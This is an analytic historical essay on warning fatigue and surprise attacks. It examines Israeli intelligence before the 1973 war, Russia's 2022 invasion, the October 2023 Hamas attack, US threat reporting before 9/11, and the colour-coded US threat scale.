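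In the spring, new reports pointed to an attack in mid-May. Eli Zeira, head of military intelligence since the previous October, told the cabinet about the warnings on 24 April but rated an attack unlikely, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making*. Shalom (2024) writes in *The Roots of the "Preconception" before the Yom Kippur War* that Zeira argued Egypt knew it was militarily inferior. Dayan and the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, nevertheless began preparing for war in a redeployment called Blue-White, but no attack came.

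Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, may have meant to attack that May. According to QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), he agreed to wait because Syria's president, Hafez Assad, needed a few months to absorb new Soviet missiles and tanks. Many Israelis believed instead that their army's preparations had deterred the attack, in which case the alarm helped prevent the event it warned of.

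*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) uses Egyptian memoirs and the minutes of Israeli meetings to reject that belief. It argues that Israel's ministers and generals did not think war was imminent, and that their measures were meant for the medium and long term. It also argues that the army called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem, not because of the alarm. Popular histories often put the cost of the mobilisation at about $10 million, but if the reservists came for the parade, the army would have spent much of that money anyway.

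If the article is right, the usual story is wrong about how the spring began and wrong that the government relaxed after May. The government ordered the army to prepare for a war at the end of the summer, close to when war came, but the army did not follow the order when the signs appeared in late September. This account is hard to reconcile with Betts's second-hand report that Israeli commanders thought an attack more probable in May than in October, though they may have thought war more likely in May without thinking it imminent.

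### Who gained from the quiet spring

According to QOSHE, insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had kept his cool, and afterward neither Dayan nor Elazar would readily challenge his analyses. This differs from the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop believing warnings, because Dayan and Elazar came to trust the man who had dismissed one. A better source might restore trust in warnings, but it helps much less when a single trusted officer interprets every source.

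One month without an attack should have changed little. Suppose a prime minister trusts two advisers equally. In the spring the first puts the chance of war at 60% and the second at 10%, so she settles on 35%. No war comes. The first adviser had given that outcome a 40% chance and the second 90%, so she should now favour the second by odds of nine to four. If both give the same figures in the autumn, her estimate falls to about 25%. She should still take precautions unless they are very expensive. She would have learned even less from the spring if she had known that the enemy had only postponed the attack.

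It was easy for Israel's leaders to trust Zeira too much because military intelligence was the only body that assessed the evidence for the government. Ginsburg reports in *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* that Dayan later told the official inquiry he had never heard an estimate that disputed Zeira's. But by 5 October, five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria in Zeira's research division thought war was certain or highly likely, and the country's leaders did not know it. If false alarms had been the main cause of disbelief, these analysts would probably have been the most sceptical, because they had read more failed warnings than any minister had.

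### The belief that Egypt was not ready

The inquiry was led by Shimon Agranat, the head of Israel's Supreme Court. In its interim report the Agranat Commission (1974) gave three reasons for the intelligence failure:

- Analysts clung to "the conception", a belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt.
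- Zeira had promised the army enough notice of any all-out attack to call up its reserves in good order. The commission found no grounds for so absolute a promise.
- Analysts explained away numerous warnings. They read Syria's deployment as defensive and Egypt's as an exercise like those of earlier years.

Of these, only the misreading of Egypt's deployment clearly involves earlier false alarms, and the commission blamed the conception for that too.

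The conception had already collapsed once, in April 1973. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* attributes the alarm that month to the arrival in Egypt of Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft, which met the condition about air power. By October, analysts were again treating Egypt as unready. The conception may have recovered partly because Egypt had received the aircraft and still not attacked in May. This is an inference, but it would explain how the conception could be so firm six months after it collapsed.

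Egypt had stopped waiting for the air power that, under the conception, it needed before attacking. Its planners expected unacceptable losses in a strike on Israeli airfields, so they decided to send ground forces across the canal first. Copple describes Zeira watching Egyptian airfields for preparations that the new plan did not need.

Israeli leaders also had political reasons for confidence. In a speech to senior security officials on 17 July, Dayan said that the United States and the Soviet Union did not want war and would deal with the Middle East through meetings and pressure. Shalom thinks that Israel's low estimate of the risk also rested on its view of Arab politics and society. At a General Staff meeting on 16 April, someone, most likely Zeira, had warned that the Egyptians would fight if they decided to, even if the Russians told them not to. Eight days later, Zeira stressed to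 the cabinet that the Soviet Union was telling the Arabs that war would be a disaster.

Egypt and Syria encouraged this confidence. The BESA Center (2020) describes a post-war army investigation which found that they knew how heavily Israel relied on its judgement that the Arabs were deterred, and so supplied a large amount of false information about their fears. Israel's main ally, the United States, did not provide an independent check either. Bar, a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, writes in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* (2025) that American intelligence accepted the Israeli view that the troops were on exercise and passed it back to Israel, which took it as confirmation.

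### Trusting a silent alarm

Israel received 11 warnings from foreign intelligence sources that September, by QOSHE's count, before King Hussein of Jordan flew in on the 25th to tell Meir that Egypt and Syria were planning a joint attack. Ashraf Marwan, an adviser to Sadat and a source for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, warned of war on 1 October.

Dayan and Elazar were uneasy about the enemy build-up but believed they had a fail-safe alarm in the "special means", military intelligence's taps on Arab communication lines, which were supposed to give good notice of an attack. Using the taps risked their discovery. The Forward's *In the Trenches, Panic and Disillusionment* cites former analyst Uri Bar-Joseph's account that the two men asked Zeira whether he had switched the taps on, and that he falsely said he had. Colonel Menachem Digli told the Agranat Commission that two or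 three times a day, from Sunday to Thursday, he had pressed Zeira to use the army's listening devices. By his account, they first operated at midnight on Friday, 14 hours before the war.

This was more a failure of reliance than of compliance. Dayan and Elazar took an alarm's silence as evidence of safety, although nobody had turned the alarm on. The cry-wolf effect does not explain their mistake, because false alarms in the Illinois experiment made students less willing to relax when the alarm was silent.

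The leaders also took some of the warnings seriously. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) reports that Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front line on 5 October. But most of Israel's strength lay in its reserves, and mobilising them carried a political burden. Ginsburg suggests that leaders may have held back partly to show the world powers that Israel had not started the war. An official with that concern could believe a warning and still decide not to mobilise the reserves.

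Israeli military intelligence still called war a "low probability" on 5 October 1973. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*, Marwan's final warning reached Israel at 4 a.m. the next day, ten hours before the attack. The Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* records that Meir met her ministers and generals at 8.05 a.m. to decide how many reservists to call up. She chose full mobilisation. The war, which killed 2,656 Israelis, started at about 2 p.m., when the call-up had barely begun. Zeira had expected the attack at 6 p.m.

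Zeira supplied the best evidence for the cry-wolf reading. He told the commission that Egypt had massed troops in 1971, in 1972 and in May 1973, and that an officer who sees this "for the fourth time" takes it for a drill. But he was defending his own mistake, and he had not expected war in May either, so the false alarm could have made him more confident in his opinion but could not have caused his skepticism. Dayan and Elazar had taken the danger more seriously, so the false alarm probably affected them more, chiefly by making them reluctant to argue with Zeira.

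### How an attacker creates fatigue on purpose

Zeira's list included Egypt's exercises, and an attacker can stage such exercises deliberately. Bar-Joseph, quoted in INSS's *Strategic Surprise*, defines a surprise attack as a manoeuvre meant to create "a mistaken threat perception" in the adversary, so that the adversary's forces are in the wrong places when the war starts. Repeated exercises can create this perception without the attacker hiding any forces, and they are a good example of what Breznitz called a "cynical" danger.

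In the late 1960s Egypt began holding its yearly Tahrir exercises, which rehearsed an invasion across the canal. According to Copple, they were meant to condition Israeli intelligence to expect a surge of troops every year and not react to it. About a week before the attack, Egypt announced that it was mobilising four divisions of reservists for the exercise. On 4 October it announced that it had released 20,000 reservists, which would have suggested to an Israeli analyst watching for signs of war that the mobilisation was ending.

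Conditioning can work even on a defender who never tires of warnings, because it makes the signal less informative. Suppose an enemy attacks in one autumn out of 20 and always masses its army first. If it also masses troops in one in 20 peaceful autumns, a build-up means about a 51% chance of attack. If it holds an exercise every autumn, a build-up means only a 5% chance, the same as the base rate. Recognising the trick does not change this estimate unless the analyst can find some difference between an exercise and preparations for war.

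Enemy exercises also wear down a defender's willingness to act. Calling up reserves each time is a burden, but if the reserves stay home, officers get used to watching an enemy army assemble and doing nothing. Kam (1988), in *Surprise Attack*, studied such failures from the victim's viewpoint. That viewpoint is useful for understanding conditioning, because the enemy's troops may do much the same thing every year while the defender's understanding of it changes.

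An exercise rarely matches preparations for war exactly. The Agranat Commission noted that the deployment of October 1973 was unprecedented in its size and its orientation towards the fronts. Analysts who had compared it in detail with earlier exercises, rather than treating it as another one, would have had good reason to worry. An enemy can make such differences harder to spot by holding larger and more realistic exercises each time, although these cost more.

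A defender can also respond to the forces it faces without first deciding what they intend. The commission thought that Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week, to keep Israel's forces in proportion to the enemy's. It thought he should have recommended an extensive one by Friday morning, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. Copple similarly wants American planners to base their plans on an adversary's posture and readiness for war. Under such a rule, planners would respond to troops on exercise as they would to troops about to attack, so an enemy would gain nothing by calling a build-up an exercise.

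The drawback is having to respond every year. If the chance of attack is 5%, the cost-loss rule justifies a call-up only when it costs less than a twentieth of the damage it would prevent. A small call-up may meet that condition every autumn, while a full one would not.

### Russia and Ukraine, 2021–22

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in March and April 2021, then announced that its exercises were over and the troops would return to their bases. No invasion followed. After a second build-up began that autumn, American and British intelligence warned their governments that Russia would attack, about three months before it did.

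Before the 2022 invasion, the US government also made its warnings public. A former Defense Intelligence Agency officer writes in The Cipher Brief that the government declassified intelligence at a rare pace and volume, and that the CIA's director flew to Moscow to deliver the warning in person. The publicity did not prevent the invasion. Zvi Zamir, the head of Mossad, had similarly written on the eve of the 1973 war that Israel might avert the attack by publicising the enemy's plan, according to The Times of Israel's *Mossad head warned*.

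Making the warnings public also made any apparent failure visible. American officials generally said in public that an invasion could come any day, but news reports named 16 February 2022 as the date. On the 15th Russia announced that some units were returning to their bases, much as Egypt had announced the release of its reservists. Russia did not attack on the 16th, but it invaded on the 24th.

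Governments could thus remember two apparent false alarms, one from the spring and one from the week before. Yet the best-known sceptics gave another reason for their doubts. Copple writes that the invasion caught Germany and France off guard because they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious. General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of France's defence staff, said in March 2022 that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to be so costly that Russia would choose another option. His explanation resembles the Israeli conception, in that analysts worked out what a sensible enemy would do and expected the real one to do the same.

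The intelligence failure over Iraq also added to the doubt. On 17 February 2022 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, told the UN Security Council that he knew some people questioned American information because earlier intelligence had not been borne out. He evidently thought the doubt was common enough to need an answer, but his remark does not show how many governments disbelieved him because of those earlier failures.

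Comparing the allies helps to separate these explanations. All of them had seen the spring build-up end peacefully, so that alone cannot explain why British intelligence expected an invasion and French intelligence did not. Iraq does not fully explain the difference either, because British intelligence had made much the same mistake there. Differing views of Putin's intentions fit the pattern better. But France and Germany had opposed the Iraq war and may have been readier to distrust a second American case. British officials probably also saw more of the underlying evidence. The comparison suggests that the spring alarm was a minor cause, but does not rule it out.

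Some people held back because precautions were a burden. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January 2022 that talk of imminent war was spreading panic and hurting the economy. Governments imposed their most consequential sanctions and greatly increased weapons deliveries only after the invasion. The Cipher Brief's author was by then leading a company's intelligence team, which the author says predicted the start of fighting to within a day. The company moved its staff beforehand. Moving staff is far cheaper than imposing sanctions on a large economy, so the company could have acted sooner than governments even if both believed the warnings equally.

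### Israel before October 2023

The Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023 came almost exactly fifty years after the surprise attack of 1973, and many writers compare the two. They are most alike in the fixed beliefs of Israeli intelligence officials. Fourteen months before the 2023 attack, officials in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, dismissed a report of Hamas's plan, known as Jericho Wall, as "aspirational". Copple attributes the dismissal to a belief that Hamas could not carry out the plan and that the likely Israeli response made it implausible.

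Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* blames the failure partly on deception by Hamas. Ignorance of the enemy is a less likely explanation, since Bar credits the Israeli services with almost unprecedented knowledge of Hamas. Deception or a belief that the plan was too ambitious could each explain the failure without an earlier false alarm. To establish a cry-wolf effect, an inquiry would have to show that officials discounted a sign in October 2023 because a similar earlier sign had not been followed by an attack.

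### What case histories can establish

Historians of surprise attack usually begin with the attacks that succeeded. Kam compared eleven, from the German invasion of Denmark and Norway in 1940 to the Egyptian and Syrian attack of 1973, to find what they had in common. This is a good way to find possible causes, but it cannot show how much each cause matters.

Testing for the cry-wolf effect requires comparing surprise attacks with attacks that the defender saw coming. Suppose that false alarms preceded eight of eleven surprise attacks, or 73%. If they also preceded 16 of 22 attacks that the defender saw coming, the rate would be the same for both groups, and false alarms would not help predict which attacks surprise the defender. If they preceded only five of the 22, the case for the cry-wolf effect would be much stronger, although an attacker who keeps changing his plans could still produce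 the same pattern.

Crises that ended without an attack are even easier to overlook, partly because leaders who heed an alarm rarely set up a commission to find out why no war came. In February 1960 Egypt surprised Israel by moving its army towards Israel's largely undefended southern border, but no war followed, and few people outside Israel remember the episode. If a large Israeli mobilisation on 1 October 1973 had led Sadat to call off his attack, Zeira could have cited the lack of an attack as further proof that Egypt was only exercising.

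Inquiries after a disaster have their own biases. Witnesses are protecting their careers. Dayan told the Agranat Commission that it had been up to Elazar to ask for the reserves, and Zamir said that Mossad was not a forum for assessments. Commissioners can also start with a view of what went wrong. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* notes that one member, Yigael Yadin, had already favoured, in a 1963 report, giving the prime minister a range of views from several intelligence chiefs. He and his colleagues then concentrated on Zeira and his head of research. Yadin may have been right both times, but the fact that he reached the same view twice is weak evidence for it.

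Documents written before anyone knew the outcome are more reliable than later recollections. The minutes of April 1973 show what Zeira told the cabinet while an attack in May was still possible, and they cast doubt on what people later remembered about the mobilisation. Historians could use similar records to test for warning fatigue by comparing what the same officials said about similar evidence before and after a false alarm. They would need to include crises that ended peacefully as well as those that ended in war.

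## Threat reporting before 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's terrorist organisation, hijacked four airliners and crashed three of them into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. American intelligence officers had warned since the spring that al-Qaeda was about to attack. There is only weak evidence that leaders had stopped believing the warnings. There is better evidence that analysts had more reports than they could study, and that the agencies protecting the United States at home had no plan for acting on a warning.

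Most of this evidence comes from two official inquiries. The House and Senate Intelligence Committees' *Joint Inquiry into Intelligence Community Activities Before and After the Terrorist Attacks* (2002) examined the intelligence agencies. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of its 2004 report, covers the warnings of summer 2001 and the government's response. The White House refused to tell the committees which warnings the president had received, so the figures on what he read come from the Commission.

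### What each reader received

| Channel | Readers | Volume in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Communications intercepted by the National Security Agency (NSA) | Intelligence agencies | At least 33 that suggested an imminent attack, May to July |
| Senior Executive Intelligence Brief | Senior officials, including the Attorney General | 18 of 298 articles in June mentioned Islamic extremists |
| President's Daily Brief | The president and a handful of top officials | More than 40 articles related to bin Laden, 20 January to 10 September |

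Even in June, when the senior officials' brief covered bin Laden most, 94% of its articles did not mention Islamic extremists. The president's brief had six to eight articles a day. If it appeared six days a week, it carried about 1,400 articles over the period, and about 3% of them, or slightly more than one a week, related to bin Laden.

These counts understate what leaders heard, because CIA director George Tenet met the president every day and lobbied other officials in person. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage remembered him "literally pounding on desks".

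The 33 intercepts are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Hill (2002), in *Joint Inquiry Staff Statement, Part I*, told Congress that none of them gave a place, time or method, and that it was unclear whether any of the speakers knew of a plot first-hand. In July, someone who had recently been in Afghanistan reported that "everyone is talking about an impending attack". If the speakers were all repeating the same rumour, the 33 intercepts might be only slightly stronger evidence than a single intercept.

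Analysts and White House staff faced far more material than the president did. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) reports that Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, put the number of warnings about terrorist threats in the tens of thousands, and "probably hundreds of thousands". An analyst who has to sort thousands of reports could easily be overwhelmed, while a president who reads about bin Laden once a week is unlikely to be, though he might get tired of the subject.

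### From the first advisory to the August brief

The agencies issued their first advisory of the spring at the end of March, and the reported targets kept changing after that. One source said Abu Zubaydah, a major figure in al-Qaeda's plots around the millennium, was planning an attack in a country analysts thought might be Israel, or perhaps Saudi Arabia or India. In early May a man walked into the FBI and described a plan to attack London, Boston and New York. On 24 May, officials dealt with reports of plots in Yemen and Italy and of a cell in Canada that might attack the United States. Cofer Black, head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, told the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, that the threat stood at 7 out of 10, compared with 8 during the millennium alert.

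The reports became more urgent in June, and one warned of something "very, very, very, very" big. On 21 June, the US military command for the Middle East raised the protection level for its troops in six countries to Delta, the highest. The next day the CIA told its station chiefs that al-Qaeda might carry out a suicide attack on an American target within days. Clarke wrote to Rice on 28 June that the signs of planning "had reached a crescendo" and that an attack was likely in July.

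Clarke and the FBI's head of counterterrorism, Dale Watson, were among those who feared an attack on the Fourth of July, but the holiday passed quietly. Clarke's interagency group still decided to maintain the alert, which suggests that false alarms had not been eroding officials' belief in the threat. On 5 July Vice President Dick Cheney asked the Saudi crown prince for help, and the CIA told the Attorney General, John Ashcroft, that a significant attack was imminent.

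In mid-July, new reports suggested that bin Laden had delayed his plans, perhaps by up to two months. Clarke told Rice on 27 July that the spike in reporting had stopped. He asked her to keep readiness high through the August holidays because another report suggested that al-Qaeda had only postponed an attack by a few months. On 3 August the agencies advised that the threat would probably continue indefinitely.

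President Bush had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States, so the CIA wrote an article on the question. "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US" appeared in the president's brief on 6 August. It was the brief's 36th item on bin Laden or al-Qaeda that year, and the first about a possible attack inside the country.

Two of the analysts who worked on "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", an article in the President's Daily Brief of 6 August 2001, saw it as a chance to tell President Bush that the danger was current and serious. Bush told the 9/11 Commission that he had found it historical. The article described al-Qaeda as dangerous, which he said he already knew, and he was heartened to read that the FBI had about 70 investigations under way. The text can be read either way. Much of it describes events from 1997 to 1999, but it also mentions recent surveillance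 of federal buildings in New York and a telephone warning from May about an attack with explosives.

Neither Clarke's group nor the National Security Council met to discuss the article. The Commission found no sign that Bush and his top advisers again discussed a possible al-Qaeda attack in the United States before 11 September.

### Signs that leaders had heard enough

The most direct evidence of fatigue in a leader is disputed. Thomas Pickard, the FBI's acting director in the summer of 2001, told the 9/11 Commission that after two briefings on the threats, Attorney General John Ashcroft said he did not want to hear about them any more. Ashcroft denied it. Pickard said he kept briefing Ashcroft on terrorism but left out the "chatter" the government was picking up.

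If Pickard's account is right, he held back later warnings because Ashcroft was impatient with earlier ones. That still would not explain why Ashcroft was impatient. Two briefings are not many to grow tired of, although he also received the senior officials' brief. Most of the reports he heard about concerned threats overseas, and he may have thought those were other people's responsibility.

Other officials wondered whether al-Qaeda was deceiving them. In July Rice's deputy, Stephen Hadley, told Tenet that Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defence, questioned the reporting because bin Laden might be trying to study how the United States reacted. In June Clarke had considered whether the threats were merely psychological warfare, but he thought they were too sophisticated for that, and the CIA agreed. On 30 June the senior officials' brief carried an article called "Bin Ladin Threats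 Are Real", which suggests that its writers knew some readers had doubts.

Suspecting deception is different from the cry-wolf effect, because a reader can suspect a trick in the first threat report she sees. But a long run of threats without an attack may have made a trick seem more plausible, so the two are hard to separate here.

Some of the officials who gave warnings clearly felt ignored. A senior official at the Counterterrorist Center told the Commission that he and a colleague had considered resigning to make their concerns public. A former chief of the CIA's bin Laden unit told the House and Senate Intelligence Committees that between 1996 and 1999 most of the intelligence agencies regarded its work as "eccentric and, at times, fanatic". The unit had that reputation by 1999, so the warnings of summer 2001 cannot have caused it.

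The August brief could also be a case of habituation, since Bush remembered it as covering something he already knew. But he had asked for the information himself, which suggests he was still paying attention. The brief also contained no date or target for him to act on.

### Overloaded analysts

The evidence of fatigue is stronger among the people who handled the raw reports. Staff in the CIA and FBI units that followed bin Laden told the inquiry that the volume of information and work had seriously overwhelmed them. According to Hill, the Counterterrorist Center had five analysts working full-time on bin Laden's network after 2000, up from three in 1999. The FBI's international terrorism analysis unit had one analyst for al-Qaeda on the day of the attacks.

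The CIA tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the future hijackers, to a meeting in Malaysia in January 2000, then lost him and his companions in Bangkok. That March it received a cable reporting that Nawaf al-Hazmi, another future hijacker, had flown to Los Angeles, but nobody acted on it. In the summer of 2001 a CIA officer asked an FBI analyst to go through the old material again in her free time. She began on 24 July and found the cable on 21 August. By the next day, she and a colleague had learned that al-Mihdhar had re-entered the United States on 4 July, the day Clarke and Watson had feared an attack.

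The 9/11 Commission sympathised with officers who were "drowning in information" and had to decide what mattered without being asked for any particular action. But overload was only one reason for the delay. The CIA had also failed to put the two men on a watchlist. Officials misunderstood or overestimated the legal limits on sharing intelligence with criminal investigators, and more analysts would not have removed those limits.

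Tiredness may have contributed to the original mistake. The trail went cold just after the millennium alert, and the head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit acknowledged that his staff had perhaps suffered a letdown after weeks of tension and long hours. Jordan had arrested 16 al-Qaeda terrorists in December 1999, and an American customs officer had caught Ahmed Ressam crossing from Canada with explosives meant for Los Angeles airport. These threats were real, so the staff's tiredness did not come from false alarms.

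### Why general disbelief does not fit

Leaders did a great deal overseas in response to the warnings, which suggests that they had not stopped believing them. The US Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain, a Marine Corps exercise in Jordan was halted, and the State Department closed the embassy in Yemen. Emergency response teams stood ready to leave on four hours' notice. The CIA pressed foreign governments to break up al-Qaeda cells, which led to operations involving 20 countries. The 9/11 Commission thought the resulting arrests might have prevented attacks on two or three American embassies.

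Some of the summer's false alarms may therefore have been successes. There were also signs in late June that tighter American security had delayed al-Qaeda's plans.

Fatigue also cannot explain inaction by people who never received the warnings. The Commission's staff spoke to FBI agents around the country and found little evidence that concern about the threat had spread beyond the New York office. Newspapers and television carried very little about terrorism that summer, apart from coverage of the trials of people already caught. The Joint Inquiry's *Final Report, Part 1* (2002) concluded that the government had done too little to alert the public, because officials assumed that an attack on this scale could not happen in the United States.

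Officials took most of the overseas precautions in June and July, when reports were arriving constantly. These precautions show that frequent warnings did not stop officials from acting then, but they are weaker evidence about August, when fewer reports were arriving. Some leaders might have been fatigued by that point. The quiet response to the August brief is equally consistent with fatigue and with the president believing that the FBI was handling the matter.

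### Warnings without a place or date

The summer's reports amounted to strategic warning. Hill found that before 11 September the agencies had general signs of an attack but nothing that identified precisely where, when and how it would happen.

Vague warnings can be hard to use. In August the CIA asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to warn the security directors of US airlines about six Pakistanis in Bolivia who might be planning a hijacking, a bombing or an act of sabotage. The CIA did not know which airline they had in mind, or when. Eleven places had come up in their discussions, including Atlanta, Cuba and Moscow. The group had no connection with al-Qaeda's plot. A security director who received many such messages could reasonably have filed them without taking action.

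The reports gave few details, and those usually pointed to an attack overseas. Before the summer of 2001, al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa and the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen. Watson told the House and Senate Intelligence Committees that he had been "98 percent" confident that the next attack would also be abroad. That was the majority view, despite a modest but fairly steady stream of reports since 1998 about plans to attack inside the United States.

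Watson's figure was surely an impression rather than a calculation, but it shows how a reasonable forecast can lead to a poor decision. If an attack was almost certain, as many officials believed, his figure implied about a 2% chance of an attack in the United States. Under the cost-loss rule, a 2% chance justifies any precaution that costs less than 2% of the damage it would prevent. Officials could have considered a domestic attack very unlikely and still tightened airport security.

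### A playbook abroad and none at home

A member of Clarke's staff told the 9/11 Commission that the foreign and domestic responses differed because the agencies that worked overseas had experience with such threats and already had a "playbook", so they did not need instructions. The domestic agencies had no such plan, and nobody told them to write one.

On 5 July, officials from several domestic agencies, including the FAA, the Coast Guard and the immigration service, came to the White House for a briefing on the threat, which concentrated on dangers overseas. Nobody asked the officials how they planned to respond or told them what to do. They left believing that they could brief their superiors but could not send advisories to their field offices. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary she could share, but never received one. A National Security Council official remembered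 the instructions differently. He said that the group had asked people to take the information back to their agencies and "do what you can" with it, within the rules on secrecy, which still left each agency to work out its own response.

Written warnings also gave recipients little guidance on what to do. On 2 July the FBI asked federal agencies and state and local police to "exercise extreme vigilance" but suggested no specific action to prevent an attack. The FAA mostly urged airlines to "exercise prudence". On 19 July Pickard told the heads of the FBI's field offices to have evidence teams ready to move in case of an attack. This instruction was specific, but it would help only after an attack.

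Senior officials who believed the warnings assumed that someone else was acting on them. Rice understood that the FBI had told its 56 field offices to increase surveillance of suspected terrorists, but the FBI could find no record of such an order. Ashcroft assumed that the FBI was doing what it needed to do, and later admitted that this had been a dangerous assumption. Dayan and Elazar had been similarly reassured in 1973 by wiretaps that nobody had switched on.

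The contrast between foreign and domestic agencies does not isolate the effect of planning, because the reports about foreign targets were also more specific. A threat to the embassy in Yemen, for example, named a building that the State Department could close. The Commission thought vagueness partly explained the weak response at home. Yet many of the overseas reports were vague too, and commanders still raised the alert level to Delta across six countries. They could do so because Delta was already established and everyone under their command knew what it required.

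In the summer of 2001, the FAA issued both general circulars and a specific security directive. The circulars brought no new security measures. The directive, issued on 21 August, named nine people with links to terrorism and required airlines to give them extra scrutiny if they tried to board a plane. None of the nine had any connection with the hijackers. But the CIA and FBI concluded that week that al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers, was probably in the country, and no one told the FAA. The House and Senate Intelligence Committees thought that a similar directive could have subjected him and al-Hazmi, another hijacker, to detailed searches.

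A search might not have stopped the plot. The 9/11 Commission doubted that watchlisting the two men alone would have prevented the attacks, because al-Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country. Still, the directive shows that a domestic agency could act on a warning when it had a name to look for and a procedure to follow.

### How the country mobilised for the millennium

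Domestic agencies had mobilised once before, in December 1999, so a lack of planning cannot have been the whole problem. In the last weeks of that year the FBI shared far more information than usual. Warnings reached airport managers and local police departments that had not seen such material before. Leaders in Congress and the executive branch gave terrorism frequent attention.

The Commission gives several reasons. People were already nervous about possible computer failures at the turn of the year. The arrests in Jordan and of Ressam then gave them proof of real plots, and television news covered Ressam's arrest for a week. Americans could picture the danger as a man with explosives in his car, and calls swamped the FBI's field offices.

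In 2001 Tenet and Clarke tried just as hard to raise the alarm, but nearly all their evidence was secret. They had no arrest to show the public and no widespread anxiety to build on. In August, immigration officers in Minnesota detained Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behaviour at a flight school had aroused suspicion. His arrest might have helped. CIA leaders heard about him under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but nobody connected him with the summer's warnings.

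The comparison suggests that agencies without a plan can still respond if the danger is concrete and widely known. But a government cannot count on catching a terrorist at the right moment, so preparing is safer.

### Preparing the response before the warning

After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence agencies spent decades working out how to avoid another surprise attack. The 9/11 Commission found four steps that most of their methods shared:

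1. Imagine how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify signs that would reveal preparations for the most dangerous kinds.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs where possible.
4. Adopt defences against the most dangerous kinds, or at least arrange to get earlier warning of them.

The Commission concluded that the agencies had "not really tried" these methods against al-Qaeda, except for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the methods themselves had not failed in 2001. The Counterterrorist Center never analysed how terrorists might use a hijacked aircraft as a weapon. The Commission believed that analysts who did so would soon have noticed that the terrorists needed a pilot who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Flight training would then have been an obvious sign to watch for. An FBI agent in Phoenix had written to headquarters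 on 10 July about suspicious men training at flight schools in Arizona, and Moussaoui was detained five weeks later. Without that analysis, neither the agent's warning nor the detention stood out among the other reports.

The fourth step matters most for warning fatigue. The Commission listed measures that a serious study of suicide hijacking could have led to, such as searching passengers whom the computer screening system had flagged, warning crews about a new kind of hijacking and strengthening cockpit doors. Airlines could have started the searches within days, but new doors would have taken so much longer that a warning in late June would have come too late to begin designing them.

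A leader who has such a list can decide more easily whether a weak warning deserves action. Suppose extra searches cost $5 million a week and would prevent one in four hijackings, each of which would cause $10 billion of damage. The searches would avert an average of $2.5 billion of damage per attempt, so they are worthwhile whenever the chance of an attempt that week exceeds 0.2%. She could continue them all summer on evidence far too weak to justify closing the airports. Without the list, she is more likely to see a choice between shutting everything down and telling people to be careful.

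Prepared responses have drawbacks. Wolfowitz's worry that bin Laden was studying American reactions applies to any prepared response, because an enemy who triggers it several times can learn what it contains. A plan can also prepare people for the wrong threat. Airline crews had been trained for hijackings, but of a different kind from the one they faced on 11 September, and a plan for protecting embassies does not protect an office building in New York.

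### Whether the reports were about this plot

Arguments about ignored warnings depend on whether the warnings concerned the 11 September attacks. The 9/11 Commission wrote that it could not say for certain that they did.

Some of the reports were consistent with the 11 September attacks. Sources spoke of a "spectacular" attack, and the delay of up to two months reported in mid-July would have ended in mid-September. A CIA report of 12 June said Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who turned out to be the plot's organiser, was recruiting people to travel to the United States and meet colleagues there for attacks. But most reports pointed to other countries, and al-Qaeda did not share the details of major plots widely among its members. Many of the people the NSA overheard may have known only that something was coming, or may have been talking about one of the plots that foreign police broke up. Two messages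 that the NSA intercepted on 10 September and translated on the 12th suggested imminent terrorist activity, but it is unclear whether they referred to the hijackings.

If most of the summer's reports were about other plots, the hijackings were closer to a missed threat than to a true warning that leaders disbelieved. It is also unclear whether taking the reports more seriously would have helped. A president who believed every report might have sent more guards to embassies in the Middle East. The Joint Inquiry thought that the agencies had missed chances to disrupt the plot, but that no one would ever know what might have happened if they had connected the information they held.

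## Colour codes and national threat levels

In the months after 11 September 2001, American officials issued so many general warnings that people could not tell whether one week was more dangerous than the last. *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman, 2015) describes how the governor of California spread a false claim that al-Qaeda was plotting to blow up the Golden Gate Bridge, and how an FBI warning put 18,000 police agencies on high alert for over two months. A former homeland security official told Grossman that the public had no baseline for judging such statements.

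In March 2002 Tom Ridge, the head of the White House's Office of Homeland Security, announced a colour-coded national threat scale, the Homeland Security Advisory System. It had five levels: green (low risk), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The system lasted nine years, but many of the people it was meant to alert had stopped paying attention long before it ended. Warning fatigue from false alarms was only one of several reasons they stopped responding.

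### What a single colour leaves out

An analyst assessing a plot has to judge how likely it is, how many people it could kill, where and when it might happen, and how reliable the sources are. A coded level reduces all of this to one word. The public can remember the word, and the government can announce it without exposing its sources, but nobody can tell from it what the analyst knew.

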